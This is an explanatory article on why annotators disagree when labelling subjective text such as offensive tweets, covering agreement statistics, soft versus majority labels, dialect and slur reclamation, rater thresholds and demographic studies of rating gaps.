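# How annotators' backgrounds and views affect the labels given to subjective text

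## Annotators, labels and disagreement

Data annotation means reading texts, or viewing images and recordings, and writing down a judgement about each one. Developers use these judgements to train and test software that filters abuse on social media, sorts news coverage by political slant or checks a chatbot's replies for harm. The people who make them are called annotators, raters or coders, and each text they judge is an item. Almost all careful readers give the same answer on many items, but with subjective text, competent, attentive readers can reasonably disagree, for example about whether a joke is offensive or an article is biased. The answer in the dataset then depends partly on whom the developers asked.

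### From a text to a label

Annotation starts with written guidelines that tell annotators what to look for. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) studied offensive language in 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Their guidelines defined offensive language as, roughly, rude, violent or vulgar wording meant to insult a person or group. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark tweets as offensive or not. Five native speakers from the US judged each tweet. To catch careless work, the team included in every batch of five tweets one that three linguists had already labelled the same way. They discarded any batch in which the worker got that tweet wrong, and later removed all workers who scored below 70% on these checks.

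*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports five workers' answers for a tweet that reads "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." Two chose "not offensive" and three chose "offensive". Each answer is a rating, and the label is the single value that the dataset's creators store. Under majority vote, the label is "offensive". A developer who downloads only the labels cannot tell this tweet from one that all five workers rated offensive. A soft label instead keeps the proportions, here 0.4 for "not offensive" and 0.6 for "offensive".

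The majority label can also change with the choice of annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators would find the tweet offensive, a new random panel of five would still label it "not offensive" about one time in three.

Developers train a model by adjusting its settings until its predictions match the labels, then test it by comparing its predictions with labels it has not seen. The choice of label therefore decides what counts as a mistake. If one model gives the tweet a 60% chance of being offensive and another gives it 99%, both are right when judged against the majority label. Cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the shares among the raters, is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second. The organisers of the 2023 task, a competition for models that learn from disagreement, made cross-entropy their main measure.

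Workers often disagreed on this dataset, partly because the team had deliberately picked many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed. All five workers agreed on about 43% of the tweets, and about 28% split three to two. In 2021, classifiers reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.91 on the unanimous tweets and 0.62 on the three–two splits. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) repeats the comparison with several models and finds the same drop. Some of that drop must come from the labels, since a second panel would have reversed many of the three–two decisions.

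Majority voting remains the most common way to settle a label, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), but dataset creators also use other methods. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators, eight that settled disputes in meetings and nine that discarded the disputed items. In AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, the creators gave "hate" priority when four annotators tied two against two.

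### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because one of them misreads the text, forgets an instruction or clicks the wrong button. They can also disagree because of ambiguity in the guidelines or the text, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. In "Berlin decided", the city's name stands for a government, and annotators will differ over whether to mark it as a place or an organisation unless the guidelines specify which. A slur that its targets have reclaimed may or may not be hate speech, depending on who wrote it. Finally, two people can understand the text and the instructions in the same way and still judge the text differently.

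Any of these could explain the disagreement over the tweet about German tourists. A worker may have hurried. The word "this" in the tweet refers to something outside it, perhaps a video, and without seeing that, nobody can be sure whether the writer is mocking Germans or reporting what others think. Or all five workers may have read the tweet as a jibe at a nationality but disagreed about whether such a jibe is offensive.

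Researchers often classify the causes of disagreement differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, groups them into factors in the data, the task and the annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. The latter paper separates the causes because their remedies differ. Better training reduces errors, clearer instructions or more context reduce ambiguity, and neither should be expected to remove differences in values.

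Finding the cause of a particular split is much harder than listing the possible causes. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) categorised 2,574 tweets with split ratings from the 2021 dataset by the likely cause of disagreement. They attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to carelessness. A linguist inferred these causes from the wording of the tweets, without asking the workers, so the two-thirds share for subjectivity is an informed guess about one dataset. About 40% of the tweets also fitted more than one category, and quality checks had already removed the most careless workers.

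More ratings would help to rule out random error, because the dominant answer should increasingly outnumber occasional mistakes as the panel grows. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which this did not happen even with about 50 workers per item. Such lasting splits show that random error does not explain all disagreement. They do not show whether the rest comes from ambiguity or from differences between readers, because a sentence with two meanings can produce the same split as a public with two attitudes.

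Asking annotators for their reasons helps separate errors from real disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), another study of textual inference, had four annotators explain every label they gave to 500 items. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By that test, 188 of the 500 items contained an error, but many items still had more than one valid label after the errors were removed. The items came from a set with known disagreement, so the error rate will not apply to ordinary data. The annotators also read each other's explanations during the second round, so some may have changed their minds about labels that were not mistakes.

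A third kind of evidence comes from asking the same person the same question twice. Disagreement between annotators probably reflects stable views if each repeats their own answers, and ambiguous items or careless work if they also contradict themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, tested this with 16 annotators on 50 high-disagreement items from each of four tasks, with two weeks between rounds. Across the tasks, people repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time. On the offensiveness items, which came from the 2021 tweet dataset, they agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with another person 68.3% of the time.

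That six-point gap is small, so the count by Sandri and colleagues should be treated with caution. Much of what looks like a difference of views on disputed tweets may be individual annotators labeling inconsistently. Still, the method is unproven. Two researchers who sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones often disagreed, and their categories did not match the consistency scores. A stable gap between groups of annotators who judged the same items would be more direct evidence of differences between readers, but detecting one requires separate statistical tests.

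### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same ratings. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs of ratings that match. The tweet about Germans has five ratings, which make ten pairs. The three "offensive" ratings form three matching pairs and the two "not offensive" ratings form one, so agreement is 40%. The dataset's percentage agreement is the average over all its items.

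Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree. The term p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their overall rate of "offensive" answers but gave those answers without regard to the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 tweets:

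| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "offensive" | 45 | 1 |
| Both say "not offensive" | 45 | 89 |
| Only the first says "offensive" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "offensive" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the balanced set each rater calls half the tweets offensive, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. In the skewed set each rater calls 6% offensive, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, which leaves the raters little room to improve on chance. Raw agreement is still 90%, but 89 of those 90 agreements are on tweets that neither rater called offensive. The raters agreed on only one of the 11 tweets that at least one of them called offensive. Offensive posts are rare in many collections, so high percentage agreement alone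 is weak evidence that annotators recognise the same offences.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a graded scale, it can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Alpha is about 0.80 and 0.12 for the two sets in the table. Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected measure for more than two raters.

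Low agreement coefficients are normal for subjective text. Belay and colleagues cite 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Neither figure shows why the annotators differed, and Xu and Jurgens object that agreement coefficients do not distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators. Harvey and colleagues argue that even high agreement shows only that a measurement is repeatable, not that it is correct. For example, annotators who all miss the same piece of slang can agree on the wrong label.

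### What the guidelines ask for

How much annotators agree also depends on what they are asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they all apply one standard, whatever they think themselves. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

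"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" compared descriptive and prescriptive annotation on 200 Twitter posts, using three groups of 20 annotators, all based in the UK. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached 73.9% agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed rules to consult, and reached 93.7% agreement, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition but no detailed rules. It reached 72.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.15, so the definition alone did not raise agreement above the descriptive group's level.

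The team had chosen posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the difference in agreement matters more than the absolute levels. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people could follow the rules, not that the rules were good. Somebody has to decide which belief the rules will express, and no set of rules covers every post. Descriptive guidelines provide no agreed standard, so a sincere minority view and a mistake look alike in the data.

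Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind superior, but they criticise datasets whose creators never chose between them. They examined 11 English datasets of abusive language and judged that only five closely matched either kind. The guidelines used to label the tweet about Germans show the problem. Leonardelli and colleagues asked workers "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" and then told them to judge "independently from your opinion". One worker could reasonably have reported a personal reaction while another applied the written definition. The three–two split is therefore hard to interpret as either a difference of opinion or two workers' failure to follow a rule.

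### Merging the ratings or keeping them

Perspectivism is the view that when ratings differ because readers differ, they should be kept rather than averaged away, since a majority vote can erase minority readings. Xu and Jurgens credit its formal statement to a 2023 paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile. An earlier version, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), already divides perspectivism into a weak and a strong form.

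Weak perspectivists collect many ratings for each item, or have several experts discuss it, but still reduce the result to one label. They might give reliable raters more weight, or keep only items that at least 12 people have rated with a statistically significant majority. Strong perspectivists keep the separate ratings through training and testing. They may train a model on soft labels, or have it predict each annotator's answer as well as the majority's. Weak perspectivists would still label the tweet about Germans "offensive", while strong perspectivists would also use the two dissenting ratings to train the model.

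Later authors use the terms less consistently. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey, defines the weak form as merely collecting and analysing separate ratings. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, treats it as also assuming that a correct answer exists. The 2021 text does not require this assumption, because it allows that researchers may gather several ratings on the grounds that raters can differ without being wrong.

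The strong form costs more because every item needs several raters, and it makes testing harder because there is no single set of correct answers to test against. It can also preserve mistakes. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement in existing datasets may reflect annotators' confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of perspective.

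### What datasets record about their annotators

Even when a dataset keeps every rating, users need a description of the annotators to know whose views the ratings reflect. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 78 report no annotator demographics. Age and gender appear in 33 each, language in 32, education in 18, sexual orientation in six and political leaning in three. In 69 cases the creators also gave no clear account of quality checks, so later users cannot judge how much of the disagreement might be error.

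Privacy is one reason datasets leave out information about annotators. In 2021 Leonardelli and colleagues withheld even the workers' identification numbers, so that nobody could work out an individual's preferences or biases. The version for the 2023 competition includes the numbers but no personal traits. Users can learn only that the five people who rated the tweet about Germans were native speakers from the US, not whether the two who saw no offence in it had anything else in common.

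## How a reader's background enters a rating

The two workers who saw no offence in the tweet about German tourists may have had different reasons. One may have known a running joke about holidaymakers and read the tweet as a version of it. A reader with German relatives might take the line personally, or might have heard it so often that they no longer notice it. Some people think it is acceptable to joke about nationalities, and others call only slurs and threats "offensive".

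A reader's background can affect a rating in four ways: what the reader recognises in the text, whether the reader belongs to the group it mentions, what the reader believes people should be allowed to say, and how bad a text must be before the reader calls it offensive.

### A threshold model

A simple model separates what a reader perceives from what the reader then calls it. Let s_ij be the severity that reader j perceives in text i, and let c_j be that reader's cut-off. The reader flags the text as offensive when

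s_ij > c_j

In this invented example, three readers rate the severity of two tweets from 0 to 10. Tweet 1 contains a phrase that is friendly in one dialect and rude in others, while tweet 2 is a plain insult.

| Reader | Perceived severity, tweet 1 | Perceived severity, tweet 2 | Cut-off | Rating of tweet 1 | Rating of tweet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | Offensive | Offensive |
| B | 3 | 6 | 5 | Not offensive | Offensive |
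| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | Not offensive | Not offensive |

B and C both rate tweet 1 "not offensive", but for different reasons. B has the same cut-off as A, but knows the dialect and perceives less hostility in the tweet. C perceives as much hostility as A does, but has a higher cut-off. A dataset that stores only the ratings doesn't show that B and C disagree about what the tweet means.

Tweet 2 helps because B flags it and C does not, but even a thousand tweets would leave some ambiguity. C would give the same answers by perceiving both tweets as 4 and using a cut-off of 5, since the answer depends only on whether perception exceeds the cut-off. Researchers therefore can't use yes-or-no answers alone to distinguish a reader who finds everything milder from one who sets a higher bar for everything. The same problem arises within a topic. A reader may perceive less hostility in posts about one group,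 or may perceive it fully but require more of it before flagging. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to deliberately change one part of the process or ask for more than a yes or no.

### Recognising a dialect

African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as a harmless equivalent of "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer trained on ratings by people who saw only the text, gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other sentence a score of 6%. In a widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets, the team also found a correlation of 0.42 between the "offensive" label and the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE.

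That correlation does not prove that annotators misread the dialect. The dataset's creators found tweets by searching for a list of hate speech terms, so the AAE tweets they collected may not be typical. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied the instructions annotators received for the same tweets.

They took 1,351 tweets, with a mix of dialects and toxicity labels, and collected five ratings of each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Separate workers took part in each of three conditions. The control group got no information about dialect. In the dialect condition, workers saw which dialect a program had inferred from the tweet's words, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. In the race condition, the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely racial background. Everyone said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether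 it could be offensive to anyone. For the AAE tweets, they answered as follows:

| Question and answer | Control | Dialect condition | Race condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Could offend anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offends me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
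| Offends me: no | 60.6% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both conditions. The average for personal offence fell from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race condition. The smaller drop in the dialect condition, to about 0.30, was not statistically significant.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation and not in the text. That seems right, but the threshold model allows two explanations for the result. Workers may have realised that a phrase was friendly, which would lower the severity they perceived. Or they may have understood the tweet the same way but become more reluctant to flag a Black author, which would raise their cut-off. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wish not to seem prejudiced could have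 influenced their answers, and about 75% of the workers described themselves as white.

Researchers could test the two explanations by having AAE speakers first sort the tweets into harmless and insulting ones. Ratings should fall mainly for the harmless tweets if the instructions improve understanding, but for both kinds of tweet if they raise the cut-off.

The experiment also varied what readers were thinking about rather than their backgrounds. If familiarity with the dialect were the main influence, Black annotators should on average find AAE tweets less offensive than white annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) tested for such a difference and found no statistically significant one (d = 0.14, about a seventh of a standard deviation). This does not rule out an effect of familiarity, because race is only a rough guide to how well someone knows the dialect. Many African Americans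 use AAE only in some contexts, and some never use it.

Missing knowledge can also make a text seem milder than it is. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler", and a reader who doesn't know this sees only a number. So annotators unfamiliar with a community's language could flag its friendly banter and miss coded attacks on it. Over a dataset, these two errors could partly cancel out in the share of texts flagged, while still making many individual labels wrong.

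### Reclaimed slurs and group membership

Some people reclaim slurs against their own group as terms of friendship or pride. Most datasets omit who is speaking and to whom, which can make this use hard to tell from an insult. An obvious remedy is to ask members of the group to label the text.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work on AI. Each participant chose one of three slurs that a group they belonged to had reclaimed: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word or the b-word. For each of 100 online texts containing that slur, they said whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted and what kind of reclamation it might be. They also said whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and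 then that the author did not.

The annotators agreed little on any question. The highest Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. Alpha on the same question was 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word. Alpha for the kind of reclamation ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. Alpha for reporting the text was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs when annotators assumed that the author was a member of the group.

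People sometimes disagreed because one recognised a reference or meaning that another missed. One reader took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Several texts with the homophobic f-word turned out to be about cigarettes, which the word also means in British slang.

Other differences came more from personal history. The team interviewed seven of the annotators. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men. Both people interviewed about the b-word grew up hearing it mainly as an attack on women and heard friendlier uses later, at college and on social media. These differences don't show up on a form that records only "LGBTQIA+" or "woman".

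The paired questions about the author show that a rating can depend on a fact outside the text. For the n-word and the f-word, annotators tended to recommend reporting fewer texts when they supposed that the author was a member of the group. The wording and the readers were the same, so the difference came from the author's supposed identity. Again, the cause could be perception, if the same words seem less hostile from an insider, or the cut-off, if readers tolerate more from insiders before recommending a report.

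The results are good evidence that members of the same group don't always interpret a text the same way. They don't establish whether members read these texts differently from outsiders, because no outsiders took part. Fewer than ten people annotated each slur. The annotators received no training, and they left blank about 12% of the required answers for the b-word. No annotator rated the same text twice, so some of the disagreement could come from guesses about missing context.

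Group membership may also raise the ratings of some texts and lower those of others. Members are more likely to recognise a coded insult against their group, which raises their rating, and a friendly use of a slur, which lowers it. A study that compares only the average ratings of members and non-members could therefore find almost no gap even if the two groups disagree about many individual texts.

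### Beliefs about the group and about speech

Readers also have opinions about the groups a text mentions, whether or not they belong to those groups. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tested whether these opinions affect how readily people judge a text to be hate speech. They recruited 1,228 US adults, balanced by age, ethnicity, gender and politics, and kept the 857 who passed checks on attention and on understanding the definition of hate speech.

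Participants used 8-point scales to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The team averaged the ratings of three traits, including friendliness, into a warmth score and used the intelligence rating as the competence score. Participants then judged 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, all of which earlier annotators had strongly disagreed about.

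Each extra point in a group's perceived competence went with 3.0% more hate speech labels on posts about that group. Perceived warmth had no significant effect. The effect of competence is small per point but adds up to about 23% between the bottom and the top of the scale. A reader who flags three of the seven posts about a group rated 1 would be expected to flag about 3.7 if the rating were 8. The published version of the study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), reports similar results with the 371 excluded people put back in.

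All participants judged the same posts, so differences between the posts cannot explain why people who rated a group as more competent flagged more. Other attitudes could explain it, since the team measured stereotypes and did not try to change them. For example, someone who sympathises with immigrants may both rate them as more intelligent and notice more attacks on them. The team suggests that untrained annotators tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent. In the threshold model, that would mean they see those attacks as less severe, but a higher cut-off for posts about those groups would produce the same counts.

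The same team found the reverse pattern in labels that 18 trained research assistants gave to 27,665 Gab posts. Instead of asking these annotators about their stereotypes, the team estimated each group's competence score from how closely the group's name is associated with words for competence in a large body of English text. Posts that mentioned groups with higher scores were less likely to be labeled hate speech. The team's explanation is that trained annotators do not see groups such as white people as targets of hate. But this comparison is between different posts, and people on Gab may write more hateful things about groups they look down on, so the result is much weaker evidence about annotators than the first one.

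Beliefs about speech may affect the cut-off for flagging text more directly. Someone who thinks people should be free to insult each other can recognize an insult and still not flag it. *Annotators with Attitudes* links some ratings to views on free speech and to racist beliefs.

### Estimating a reader's cut-off

Asking several graded questions about each text gives researchers more information than a single yes-or-no question. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues used ten questions, ranging from disrespect to support for genocide, on 50,070 social media comments. They recruited 11,143 US workers and gave each 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. The shared comments let researchers compare readers who otherwise judged different material.

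Their method is a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing that places exam questions and candidates on one scale. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it sets

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of answer k and p_(k−1) the probability of the next milder answer. The term θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the reader's cut-off, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k. The technical name for α is "severity", which can mislead because, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*, raters with higher severity are less likely to see features of hate speech in a comment.

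If a comment has θ = 1, and δ and τ_k are both 0, the log-odds for a reader with α = 0 are 1, so a reader choosing between the two neighbouring answers picks the more hateful one about 73% of the time. For a reader with α = 1.5, the log-odds are −0.5, and the reader picks the more hateful answer about 38% of the time.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the estimated cut-offs, so most of the spread between readers is not random error in the estimates. In their model, two people with very different cut-offs should give different answers, so agreement between readers matters less than whether each reader interprets the questions consistently.

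The model gains this precision by assuming that a comment has one level of hatefulness for everybody. Reader B in the earlier table breaks that assumption, because B perceives tweet 1 differently from A but perceives tweet 2 the same way. The basic model would treat part of the effect of B's knowledge of the dialect as a slightly higher cut-off and the rest as noise.

Differential rater functioning, an extension of the method, tests whether a reader's cut-off shifts with the kind of comment, instead of assuming that it stays the same. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used this approach and found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. The method can detect such a shift, but it cannot show whether these readers perceive more hostility or tolerate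 less of it.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tried to break the perception of hate speech into parts. They gave 170 people 39 statements about a post, for example that it encourages violence or judges people by stereotypes, and reduced these to 13 statements measuring five underlying judgements. They concluded that age and personality influence how people evaluate hate speech.

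Their evidence on age supports that conclusion only weakly. When they compared people above and below 33, they found no significant difference in how the statements related to the underlying judgements, or in the baseline answers to each statement. The groups differed only in the amount of unexplained variation in their answers. Only 27 participants were outside the 18–33 age group, and the study used just two posts, one hateful and one neutral. Separate questions like these could still be useful, because two readers may call a post hateful for different reasons, one seeing a threat and the other a false accusation.

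### The same reader in a different state

All four routes involve something lasting that a reader brings to the text. A rival explanation is that the same person judges differently when tired, rushed or upset. Reader A might flag both tweets in the morning. After hours of unpleasant material, A's cut-off could drift from 5 to 7, and A would give the same answers as C. Fatigue could also make A skim the tweets and perceive less in them.

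Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, develop this idea for a related task, in which annotators choose the better of two chatbot replies and developers train the chatbot on their choices. By a rater's state they mean the person's current emotions, attention and self-control. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. The evidence they cite for strain among workers comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day.

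Their main argument is that such effects need not average out. Let p₀ be the probability that raters in their normal state prefer a given reply, f the share of ratings made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes that probability. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in the Rasch model.) The average preference in the data is then

p₀ + fδ

If strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting reply, the overall preference for comforting replies rises by 3 percentage points, however many ratings the developers collect. Raters who share working conditions also don't provide independent evidence, because they are under the same pressure. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

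Nobody knows the real values of f and δ, so the size of the problem is unknown. The problem matters for research on background because annotators' state and background can vary together. If annotators in one country work longer shifts than those in another, comparing the two countries' ratings also partly compares the effects of shift length.

Repeated ratings could help to separate the effects of a reader's temporary state from those of lasting traits or views. Abercrombie and colleagues questioned the same people twice and found that they often contradicted themselves, but two rounds do not show whether a change of state was the reason. A better test would have each person rate similar texts at the start and end of a session, in random order so that difficult texts do not pile up late, and rate some of the same texts again on another day. If most readers' ratings drifted in a similar way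 within sessions, that would suggest an effect of state. If A and B still disagreed about the dialect tweet at every attempt, whether fresh or tired, the cause would more likely be something lasting.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices did not drift within sessions, or if any drift disappeared after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. Checking this requires timestamps and a code identifying each rater, which dataset creators do not always release.

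Repeated ratings can make annotators' views look more stable than they are, because people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. An annotator who is exhausted in every session will also seem consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose experiments that compare ratings under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, and note that these would need ethical review. A milder version would randomly assign people of each background to short or long sessions. If the gap between groups stayed the same in both, fatigue could not be its main cause. Researchers would still need graded questions or changes in context to learn whether the groups differ in what they perceive or in their threshold for applying a label.

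## Race, gender, age and membership of the targeted group

Researchers usually test whether background affects labels by asking many people to judge texts, recording each person's race, gender and age, and comparing how often each group flags texts on average. Most of the gaps they find are small. Men and women usually give similar ratings, and results for race and age vary from study to study. Some of the largest gaps occur only when annotators from certain groups judge texts that target certain groups.

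### A survey of 17,280 people

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Participants rated batches of 20 comments drawn from a set of 107,620 from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The team counted "moderately toxic" or worse as toxic, and estimated how much each of a rater's traits changed the odds of a toxic rating, holding the other traits constant.

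Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The last column of the table shows each odds ratio converted to a percentage, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Past target of toxic content | Never a target | 1.48 | 39% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
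| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.23 | 34% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

People over 45 did not differ significantly from those aged 35–44. The largest odds ratio was for religion rather than any of these traits. People who called religion "very important" had 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant.

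LGBTQ people are more often the targets of online abuse, which might contribute to their higher ratings. The ratio of 1.64 is adjusted for past abuse, but only crudely, because the adjustment relies on a yes-or-no question that people answered after reading 20 comments, many of them unpleasant. The "minority" category combines every group that is not white, so its small effect could hide larger effects in different directions.

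### Raters from the groups that comments mention

Kumar and colleagues used a general mix of comments. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, instead collected 25,500 news comments, choosing a third because they mentioned African Americans and a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Three pools of US raters aged 18–35 each gave every comment five ratings. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool identified as neither. The paper sometimes calls the control raters random, but a random sample would have included some members of both groups.

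The table gives the odds of each label in the two identity pools relative to the control pool.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

A ratio of 1.04 would raise a 30% share to 31%. The ratios for threats are larger, but the pools' average threat scores differed by a full point on fewer than 1% of comments.

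These averages are small, but the pools disagreed more strongly about individual comments. On a four-point toxicity scale, each identity pool differed from the control pool by at least one point on about 12% of comments, roughly as often in one direction as in the other. Four of the five control raters flagged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", and no LGBTQ rater did. All five African American raters flagged a comment pointing out that a killer was black and the victims white, but no control rater found it toxic. The team picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they don't indicate how common such disagreement is.

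Some of the 12% must be due to chance, since two panels of five from the same pool would also sometimes differ by a point. Goyal and colleagues stress that 71% of the high-disagreement comments mention an identity, against about 49% of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly. The contrast is less striking because two-thirds of the whole collection mentioned one of the two groups by design, so 71% is close to the overall share. The comments with matching averages probably include many that nobody would flag.

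### A cross-section of the US public

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from four tasks. In the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from a set of 1,500 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, 0.29 points more than white participants and 0.59 points more than Hispanic participants. Compared with people aged 18–25, those aged 60–64 rated the comments 0.31 points higher, and those between 25 and 39 rated them 0.14 to 0.19 points lower. The 0.02-point difference between women and men was not significant.

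A second set of 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, including versions that 257 other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Black participants again gave higher scores than Asian participants, by 0.19 points, and people aged 60–64 gave higher scores than the youngest group, by 0.25 points. Women rated the emails 0.04 points less polite than men did, a tiny but statistically significant gap.

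Annotators who rate comments as more offensive and emails as more polite may perceive both differently, or they may just tend to use the upper end of a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens attribute the politeness gap to culture, and they may be right, but ratings on scales that run in only one direction cannot rule out the simpler explanation. Researchers could test it by reversing the scale for half of the participants.

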